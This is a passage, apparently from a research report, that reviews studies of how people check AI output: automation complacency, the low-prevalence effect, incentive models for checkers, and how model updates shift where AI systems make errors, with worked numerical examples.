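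The meta-analysis comes closest to showing bad choices in the second case. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a person gets 70 alone and 75 with the AI's advice. She would have got 80 by accepting every AI answer, so she must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. She relied on the AI too little, or in the wrong places.

In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, participants judged hotel reviews with an AI's help. They did better than people working alone, but not as well as the AI, even when they were warned about its weak spots.

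But an average like this cannot show whether people trusted the AI too little overall or trusted it in the wrong cases, because the meta-analysis compares final scores and does not record what people believed or which answers they accepted. The person in the example could have reached 80 without knowing where the AI fails, just by knowing that it was better than she was and accepting all its answers. To get more than 80, she would need to know something about its error boundary or be able to spot individual mistakes. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that people often use AI advice badly when they make decisions, particularly when the AI is better than they are, but it does not show that a poor mental model of the AI's competence is the reason.

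The standard is also demanding. A result counts as a loss if a person does better with an AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, even though she may have no way of knowing beforehand whether she or the AI is better. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, quotes one of them as saying that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

Some combinations of people and AI are more accurate than either alone when nobody has to choose between their answers. In *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of errors that partly cancelled out. The researchers pooled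 the diagnoses by a fixed rule, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. This makes it more plausible that the losses in the meta-analysis come from how people use AI advice, although the medical study also differs in its tasks and in the number of people and models behind each answer.

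## Monitoring experiments: attention when errors are rare

As an AI system improves, the person checking its work finds fewer mistakes. If she starts to check less carefully, the finished work can contain more mistakes than it did before the improvement.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 insurance claims that an AI has processed. The AI gets 90% right, and she catches 80% of its 100 errors, so 20 get through. Her company then installs a version that gets 95% right. She has become used to finding nothing and catches only 40% of its 50 errors in the next 1,000 claims, so 30 get through.

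If p is the AI's error rate and q is the share of errors the checker catches, then p(1 − q) of the finished claims are wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses this expression to model workers paid to check AI output. Halving the AI's error rate reduces the number of wrong claims unless the share of errors the checker misses at least doubles. The share the clerk missed tripled, from 20% to 60%. She would have had to catch at least 60% of the new version's errors to keep the number of wrong claims from rising above 20.

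If the AI improves enough, fewer errors get through than at the start, even if she catches none of them. An AI that is more than 98% accurate makes fewer than 20 errors in 1,000 claims, which is already fewer than got through at the start. The AI would have to be more accurate than that to replace a better checker. If she had caught 95% of the first version's errors, only five would have got through, and the AI would need to be 99.5% accurate to match that without her checking.

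The formula leaves out right answers that the checker changes to wrong ones. Suppose the AI is 99% accurate on 1,000 claims, and the clerk corrects eight of its ten errors but also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. She then fixes eight claims and introduces errors in about 20, so the company would do better to accept the AI's answers unchecked.

Better automation often does produce better results. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people with highly reliable aids were faster and more accurate than people with less reliable ones. An aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can be worse than none. So whether the clerk's story is typical depends on how fast people's checking deteriorates, and why.

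### Steady automation and other work to do

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for one group, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other.

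After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine switched between reliability levels. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so the result is about steady reliability as much as high reliability. People whose automation keeps changing may have more reason to keep testing it.

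When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. That need not be carelessness, because someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the one that seldom needs attention.

Pilots seem to have the same problem outside the laboratory. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common problem with pilots' situational awareness, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason.

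Real aircraft systems fail much less often than the ones in these early experiments. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. It got worse as people gained experience with the system and was poorest when the monitoring task was complex. A single failure is more realistic than frequent ones, but it gives researchers only one hit or miss per participant, so they need many participants to estimate a detection rate well.

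As reliability rose, people's trust also rose and their monitoring declined. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, his dissertation on the same questions, Bailey (2004) reported that people who trusted automation more and used it more often monitored it less well. But an employer could not necessarily pick good monitors with a questionnaire, because experiments using complacency scales have had conflicting results. In an experiment Gawron describes, the 20 or so students with high scores on such a scale caught fewer failures than the other half of the group. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, high scorers caught far more.

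### Expecting to find nothing

People who search images for targets such as tumours or weapons also miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking out for hazards.

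When someone checks an AI's work, the targets are the AI's errors, which become rarer as the AI improves. But the effect Wolfe found is too small to cancel the benefit of a better AI. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 targets leaves 35 unfound, and missing 30% of ten leaves three. Fewer targets go unfound because the share missed rose about fourfold while the number of targets fell fiftyfold. If the clerk's checking declined only this much, the more accurate AI would clearly be better for her company.

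Part of the decline is reasonable. Suppose the clerk notices an odd phrase that is ten times as common in wrong claims as in right ones. The claim is then 91% likely to be wrong if the AI is wrong half the time, 53% if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 9% if it is wrong 1% of the time. A clerk who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would change the claim in the first two cases but not in the third. Researchers call the amount of evidence a person requires before acting her criterion. The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies how the criterion shifts when targets are rare.

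A searcher who lowers her criterion finds more targets but also raises more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and giving feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. Even a small rise in the false alarm rate would therefore affect far more women than the extra detections would.

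Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering minds. However, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) found that people's minds wandered about as much whether the automation was more or less reliable. Lapses of attention could therefore explain many individual misses without explaining why a more reliable system would cause more lapses.

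When errors are rare, the checker also gets little practice at spotting them. A clerk who examines 50 claims a day with full attention would see five errors a day from a 90% accurate AI, but one every two days from a 99% accurate one. If the errors follow a pattern, she would need ten times as long with the more accurate AI to see enough of them to learn it. Players of the assembly-line game learned where Marvin was wrong partly because it was often wrong.

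Searching for tumours differs from checking an AI's answer. The searcher sees an image without a suggested answer, while the person checking the AI sees a finished claim, which may make a mistake look plausible. Results from searches for rare targets are therefore better evidence about the effect of expectation than about how many AI errors a person would catch.

### What changes after a first failure

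People who have seen an automated aid fail check it more carefully afterwards. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check before accepting by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

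The aid gave students either five or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The instructions had told everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it, so seeing a failure made students less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis than the warning alone did.

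An early failure sharply lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline in the same way. Over the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Asking the students only about trust would have suggested that the effect of the early failure had worn off.

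Students did not become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses, although the researchers had expected them to. Among those who had not seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The groups are too small to show that experience helped, but the results do not support a steady decline in attention. The flight simulations had a different result, perhaps because an alarm alerted the students when there was something to check, whereas people in the simulator had to keep looking without a prompt. Checking a chatbot's answer resembles the students' task, while supervising a self-driving car resembles the simulator task.

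People can look at all the information they need and still miss an error. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the information they needed, but five had looked at all of it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Anyone who judged reviewers by a log of the documents they opened would count these people as careful.

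Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that between 21% and 75% of participants in earlier studies of this task accepted a wrong diagnosis, more often if they had never seen the aid fail. However, in an experiment that Gawron describes, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

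### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The simulator studies used automation that warned or diagnosed. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a more accurate AI makes professionals check less. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to each judge 44 job applications solely on the applicants' maths ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

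He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, and told them how accurate it was. They learned whether they were right on the first 12 applications but not on the other 32, which he used for the results. The table gives his estimates, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

| Help the recruiter had | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
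|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate AI | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate AI | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the better one. Those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters working alone, so the difference is better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by the better one making them less attentive.

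The difference in accuracy, on which the paper bases its main conclusion, is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it to make a ten-point scale. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.2 points higher on that scale (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have scored 85% by following all its advice, but lost about 11 points by overruling it. Those losses cannot come from inattention, because a recruiter who accepted everything without paying attention would have done better. Collins doesn't expect the accuracy result to replicate, but he is more optimistic about the results on time. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording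 ("a few mistakes" versus "some mistakes") as well as in the percentages, so it is unclear what the recruiters reacted to.

The figures in the table also imply how often recruiters followed right and wrong advice. In every 100 applications, those with the better AI accepted about seven of its 15 mistakes and rejected about 18 of its 85 right answers. Those with the weaker AI accepted only about one of its 25 mistakes and rejected about 23 of its 75 right answers. It is hard to believe that people who were right 72% of the time on their own would accept so few mistakes, and the estimates behind that figure may be off. If the pattern is real, recruiters with the better AI let more errors through, while those with the weaker AI caught more errors but also rejected more right answers.

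Dell'Acqua explains the effect on effort with a model. A recruiter can follow the AI without effort, or she can check the application herself, which always leads to the right decision but takes effort C, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. She checks only if the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than C. In a simplified case where C is 0.1 and the AI is equally reliable on every application, a recruiter with an 85% accurate AI checks everything and makes no mistakes. With a 95% accurate AI, she checks nothing and gets 5% wrong. With a perfect AI, she again makes no mistakes.

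She is still better off with the 95% accurate AI, since she gives up 0.05 in accuracy and saves 0.1 in effort. Only her employer loses, because it bears the consequences of the mistakes while she does the checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models a rational worker and shows that tiny differences in people's ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. In the simplified case, a recruiter who values her effort at 0.04 would check everything from the 95% accurate AI, and one who values it at 0.06 would check nothing.

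Experiments with language models have tested parts of this but show little about how many errors people catch when errors are rare. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, two of every five suggestions contained a mistake, far more than a good writing assistant would make. The diagram experiment from April 2026 varied how often the AI failed, but it measured what people would pay for the tool, not how well they checked its work. Even its most reliable version failed one time in ten. A useful test would give people the same assistant with errors in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of its answers, and would need thousands of answers per condition to include enough errors at the lowest rate.

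### Paying people to check

If people check too little because the pay doesn't justify the effort, an employer could pay them more for accurate work, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose, as in an example by Yin and colleagues, that catching a share q of the AI's errors takes a clerk effort equivalent to q²/2 in pay. She earns R for every claim that ends up right. Checking raises her chance of earning R only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so catching errors adds Rpq to her expected pay per claim, and she does best by choosing q = Rp.

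To make her catch 80% of the errors, the company has to pay 8 per claim if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 16 if it is wrong 5% of the time, and 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, though her effort costs only 0.32 per claim in every case. If the company keeps her pay at 8 when the AI improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, her catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, and missed errors rise from 20 to 30, as in the first example. Missed errors peak at about 31 in 1,000 claims, when the AI is about 94% accurate, and fall below the original 20 once it is more than 97.5% accurate.

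Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, use the term "human-AI contracting paradox" for the rising cost of motivating people to check an AI's work. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, they show that a company may rationally respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues prove that pay has to grow without limit as the AI's errors disappear, whether people earn a fixed amount for each right answer or their pay depends on accuracy in any other way.

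For workers who care only about their average pay, the minimum that Yin and colleagues prove necessary grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that minimum only doubles, while the fixed payment per right answer rises tenfold. The proofs assume that pay cannot be negative. A company that could charge workers for missed errors could motivate them with a smaller increase in average pay, although few people would accept such a contract.

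Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant errors in the AI's output on a random share of tasks whose answers it already knows, and pay a bonus for each planted error that the worker corrects. The clerk has to check every claim equally carefully because she cannot tell which ones contain planted errors. If 5% of claims contain one and the bonus is 16, she again does best by catching 80% of errors. The bonuses cost the company an average of 0.64 per claim, however accurate the AI is.

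The weak point is the assumption that planted errors resemble the AI's own. If the AI misreads dates but the planted errors are misspelt names, the clerk will learn to find misspelt names. Yin and colleagues suggest planting past AI errors that people have corrected. Those look natural, but a company with a very accurate AI will have few of them. Planted errors might also help by making errors less rare, as bursts of frequent targets helped Wolfe's searchers.

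It is less certain that people can simply choose to pay attention if they are paid enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. However, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that the way people are usually rewarded for decisions made with AI is one cause of over-reliance, so changing the rewards should reduce it.

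### Errors in a known place, and errors outside it

People check less when an AI fails at a steady rate, while a known weakness is supposed to make checking easier. These findings are compatible because the user knows different things in each case. A low overall error rate gives the clerk less reason to check any claim. If she knows that the errors are mostly in claims from abroad, she has a strong reason to check those, and they may be only a small part of her work.

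Suppose that 40 of the 95% accurate AI's 50 errors fall on 100 foreign claims and the other 10 are spread over 900 domestic ones. The foreign claims are wrong 40% of the time, so she has good reason to check them and catches 80% of the errors there. Only about 1.1% of the domestic claims are wrong, and at a pay of 8, the formula predicts that she catches about 9% of those errors. In total, about 17 errors get through instead of 30, and she spends less effort than when she checked every claim equally. The Wharton article likewise concludes from Bastani and Cachon's work that companies gain when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

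The flight simulation is not a clean test of this idea. The switching routine was unreliable at regular times, so people could have learned when to watch it, or they may have noticed it changing and watched it more closely throughout. Bagheri and Jamieson tested the idea more directly by telling operators when the automation was unreliable.

Nine of the 17 errors that get through in the example are now on domestic claims. These are hard to catch for all the reasons the experiments suggest: they are rare, the clerk does not expect them, she has had no practice at spotting them, and the foreign claims compete for her attention.

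Her knowledge can even do harm if it is incomplete. Suppose only 15 of the 50 errors fall on foreign claims, but she believes that nearly all of them do. She catches 80% of the foreign errors and still only 9% of the 35 domestic ones, so about 35 errors get through, compared with 30 when she knew nothing about where the AI failed. Cabrera and colleagues did not find this harm when they warned people about an AI's weak spots, but their AI was right on 19 of 20 items without a warning, so people lost little by accepting its answers there.

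Removing a known weakness also has a small drawback. If the developers fix the errors on foreign claims, ten errors are left in 1,000, and the clerk will catch perhaps one of them. The company is still better off, with about nine errors getting through instead of 17. But her checking now achieves almost nothing, so the company should not rely on it if the remaining errors are serious.

One partial remedy is to have her check a random sample of the domestic claims, however safe they seem. If she checks 100 of the 900 thoroughly, she has about a three in ten chance of finding no errors, so the sample will correct very few. It is much more useful for detecting that her mental model of the AI is wrong. If the domestic error rate were really 5%, she would have less than a 1% chance of finding no errors.

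## Studies of updates that change where an AI fails

An update can undo what a user has learned about an AI system's errors. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor spends a year learning that she can accept a classifier's advice on elderly patients. The developers then replace the classifier, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

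Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with each version of a classifier. The old version makes 50 errors, all among patients whose charts she checks. She catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. The new version makes 20 errors, all among elderly patients whose charts she no longer checks, so all 20 get through. She also keeps checking the other charts, although the new version makes no errors on those patients. The new version would have to be 99% accurate to match the old result without her help.

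If she learned where the new errors are and again caught 80% of them, only four would get through. After the update, she therefore misses 10 more errors per 1,000 patients than she did with the old classifier until she has relearned the boundary, and six fewer after that. If relearning takes 3,000 patients, she needs another 5,000 to make up for the extra errors. If the developers move the errors again before then, she would have done better to keep the old classifier.

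### Compatible updates

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) borrows the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that older programs still work with. Let h₁ be the old classifier and h₂ the new one, and let A(x, u) be true if u is the right action for input x. The user's mental model, m(x), is true if the user trusts the AI on x.

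An update is locally compatible with her mental model if the new version is right wherever she trusted the old version and it was right. Formally, for every x, if m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) are both true, then A(x, h₂(x)) is true. New errors on patients whose charts she checks anyway do not violate this condition. An update is globally compatible if A(x, h₂(x)) is true wherever A(x, h₁(x)) is, regardless of what users believe. A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every user, which helps a developer who cannot find out what each user believes.

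Few updates meet the global standard, so the researchers also measure how close an update comes to it. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)),

where A counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The doctor's old classifier was right on 950 patients, and the new one is right on 930 of those, so the score is 0.98. No classifier with 98% accuracy could score lower than that against the old one. Yet the update doubled the number of errors that got through, because the score counts every patient equally and the new errors all fell on patients she had stopped checking. For a highly accurate system, a score close to 1 is therefore weak reassurance.

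Ordinary training does nothing to keep the score high. Its usual penalty, the log-loss L, ignores what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

D = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂), and L_c = L + λ_c · D.

Here y is the right answer, and 1(h₁(x) = y) is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore gives a weight of 1 + λ_c to cases the old version got right and a weight of 1 to all others. If λ_c is 1 and the new classifier gives the right answer a probability of 60%, the penalty is 0.51 on a case the old version got wrong and 1.02 on a case it got right. The researchers also tried penalising the new version for departing from the old version's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

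### An update in the middle of the game

Bansal and colleagues tested updates in a 150-round version of their assembly-line game. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, the rule behind its errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, in which the rule gained a feature, so Marvin might now err only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the third group, the new rule also had three features but introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

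Players with the incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin never improved. Compatible updates raised the team's performance. Players learned the original rule and their scores leveled off, then fell when the incompatible update arrived, and then leveled off again.

The payoffs made this result very likely. A player who knows the original rule earns 3.2 cents a round. If all the new errors fall on objects where she trusts the AI and she doesn't notice, she accepts Marvin's answer on 80% of objects, correctly on 65% and wrongly on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. Once she learns the new rule, she can earn at most 3.4 cents a round, only 0.2 more than before. With 75 rounds left, she earns more with the update only if she learns the new rule in fewer than five rounds, and players needed dozens to learn the first one.

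The experiment is good evidence that an incompatible update disrupts people who have learned an error boundary. It cannot show that such an update is worse in the long run, because the game ended before a small gain in accuracy could make up for what players lost while relearning. By contrast, a player who doesn't notice a compatible update keeps computing the answer for every blue square and earns 3.2 cents as before, missing the extra 0.2 cents she could have earned.

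### How compatible retrained classifiers are

The researchers tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates by training classifiers on 200 examples, retraining them on 5,000, and averaging the results of 500 runs. A simple linear classifier had compatibility scores of 0.72 on reoffending data, 0.66 on credit risk data and 0.40 on data about deaths in hospital. A small neural network scored 0.53, 0.63 and 0.76 on the same datasets.

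All six classifiers improved with more data, but the researchers measured improvement by how well a classifier ranks cases (the chance that it puts a random patient who died above a random patient who survived), not by its share of right answers. A score of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with a gain in that share. If the old classifier was right on a share a of cases, the new one can be right on at most 0.4a of cases that the old one got right, plus the 1 − a that it got wrong. That total exceeds a only if a is below 62.5%. So either the old classifier was poor, or the new one ranked patients better while giving fewer right answers.

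The old classifiers were trained on only 200 examples, which also makes the scores a poor guide to real products. A classifier trained on so little data gets many cases right by luck, and no successor would get all of those right too. Companies that update deployed systems usually start with far more data and reuse most of it, so their versions should agree more often.

When the researchers raised λ_c, compatibility went up and accuracy went down. The first half of the curve was nearly flat, so a developer could avoid many new errors and lose little accuracy. Raising compatibility further reduced accuracy noticeably more.

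Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to improve the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by giving extra weight to the cases a particular user deals with. They imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's accuracy on all moles from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on facial ones, so she either loses trust in a better system or fails to notice and accepts worse advice. Their method improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against compatibility, but results varied widely. In one data set of ten students, the version of the method chosen for each student improved the trade-off by over 300% for one and made it slightly worse for three. These students were treated as users, but the model only predicted their test answers and gave them no advice.

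### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chatbot users may not know that the developer has changed the underlying model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A user who had learned in March to use GPT-4 for such questions would have done better in June with GPT-3.5, the older and generally weaker model.

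GPT-4 had stopped showing its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it called nearly every number composite. Its accuracy at counting "happy" numbers (those that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits) fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. But it improved at questions that require combining several facts.

The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. A blog post from the same summer, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that capability and behaviour are different things. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which capabilities a given prompt brings out. The post reported tests on 500 composite numbers,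 in which the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version checked the numbers for divisors, and on balance all four models were equally bad.

The two tests used different composite numbers, which could explain why the revised study's 84.0% seems to contradict this finding. The blog post left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had an obvious factor. A model that only checked divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and called everything else prime, would score about 91% on their test. The March version could therefore have scored 84% without being able to test numbers that lack small factors, and the June version had stopped using even the simple divisibility checks.

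The distinction helps users little, because they depend on what a model does with their prompts. The blog post makes the same point: a workflow that took effort to find can stop working although the capability is still there. *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, in Scientific American, quotes a July 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that most measures had improved but that performance might be worse on some tasks.

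### Right answers lost in newer updates

Later studies count negative flips, which are individual answers that an update turned from right to wrong. The share of the old version's right answers that flip is 1 minus the compatibility score. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates of small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old version correctly answered the blue whale, but the new version answered the howler monkey.

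It would help users if the lost answers were ones the old model had been unsure about. On one multiple-choice test, the old model's confidence scores ranked a lost answer as riskier than a preserved one 74% to 84% of the time, where 50% is chance. On the programming problems, they did so 44% to 64% of the time. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they describe in detail, because the old model got some of those requests wrong when the new one would have got them right.

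*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested models that were current in autumn 2026. Search companies and researchers use language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Yu and colleagues kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model version, and counted a grade as right if it exactly matched a human's. The table shows five updates under the simpler of their two prompts. The accuracy figures are averages over two data sets, and the compatibility scores can be calculated from the other columns.

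| Update | Right before | Right after | Right before, wrong after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

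The fourth column gives shares of all grades. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's right answers, but 28% of the old model's 58% accuracy is only 16 points, less than the 21-point fall in accuracy. The 28.0% of all grades amounts to nearly half of the old model's right answers.

Llama's update raised accuracy by 15 points but lost more than a quarter of the previously correct grades. The prompt also mattered. When a longer prompt had the model answer a list of questions about each passage, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised accuracy on both data sets and lost only 11.5% of grades.

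Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and got almost the same accuracy each time, so random variation does not explain the overall differences. However, the human grades are a matter of judgement, and some of the newer grades counted as losses may be ones a second human would have given. To find out why Gemini Flash models lost grades, the researchers had one of the models sort the cases and checked 50 by hand. Under the longer prompt, a third of the losses came from newer versions calling slightly relevant passages irrelevant, which someone who knew about it could correct for.

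Prompts that developers have tuned to one model version can also fail on another. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company's search application whose prompts passed every test on an older GPT-4. They passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The comparison is weak evidence about which model is better, because prompts that already passed every test could not improve, but the failures were enough to stop the company's automated release process.

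### Whether people notice

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs, using face recognition to find possible matches. In each of eight trials, the software used either a 2017 model or a more accurate 2021 one, chosen at random, and participants said whether the model had changed since the previous trial. They were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. When the model had changed, 57% said so, but 62% said it had changed when it had not.

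Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate (34 versus 18, on a scale from −100 to 100) without knowing which one they were using. They could sense quality on a single task but could not connect it to a change of model. This was difficult because nearly every trial used a new photograph, and an easy photograph makes any model look better. People who use one system for the same work every day might notice more.

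The researchers conclude that the better model hardly improved people's performance. Participants found 56% of the true matches in the search results with the old model and 63% with the new one, and made about as many false identifications with each. But the new model's search results also included 76% of the true matches in the database, compared with 54% for the old model, and the participants' percentages don't reflect this improvement. Multiplying the two percentages for each model suggests that people found roughly 30% of all the matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. So people can gain a lot from a better model without noticing the change, at least when their job is to inspect what it finds.

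People can notice an AI update through the explanations that come with its advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge, with an AI's advice, whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would repay loans. Halfway through, the AI's explanations changed but its recommendations did not, and people noticed. On the loans, which they knew something about, their trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations agreed with what they already believed. The study found no reliable evidence that people followed the advice more or less often. Because an explanation can come to sound more sensible while the AI's errors stay the same, noticing such a change may not help people learn where the AI fails.

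### Chatbots, faults and cars

Users can also blame errors on an update that never happened. When complaints about GPT-4 spread in 2023, Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that people were seeing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Such users are learning the error boundary and mistaking what they learn for a decline. This is plausible, since most people in the face-recognition experiment reported changes that had not occurred. But Willison also complained that OpenAI gave no release notes, and without them users cannot tell which explanation is right.

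In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and this time users knew about the change. Many protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Much of the protest concerned GPT-4o's warmer manner, so the episode is better evidence of attachment to a familiar model than of errors in new places. It also shows that some users will accept a less capable model to keep one they know.

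Some changes in quality come from faults in the service. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had worsened some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One of them sent some requests to the wrong servers, so whether a user got a bad answer depended partly on where the request went. Users could not see this, so experience with their own questions would not have taught them when to check an answer.

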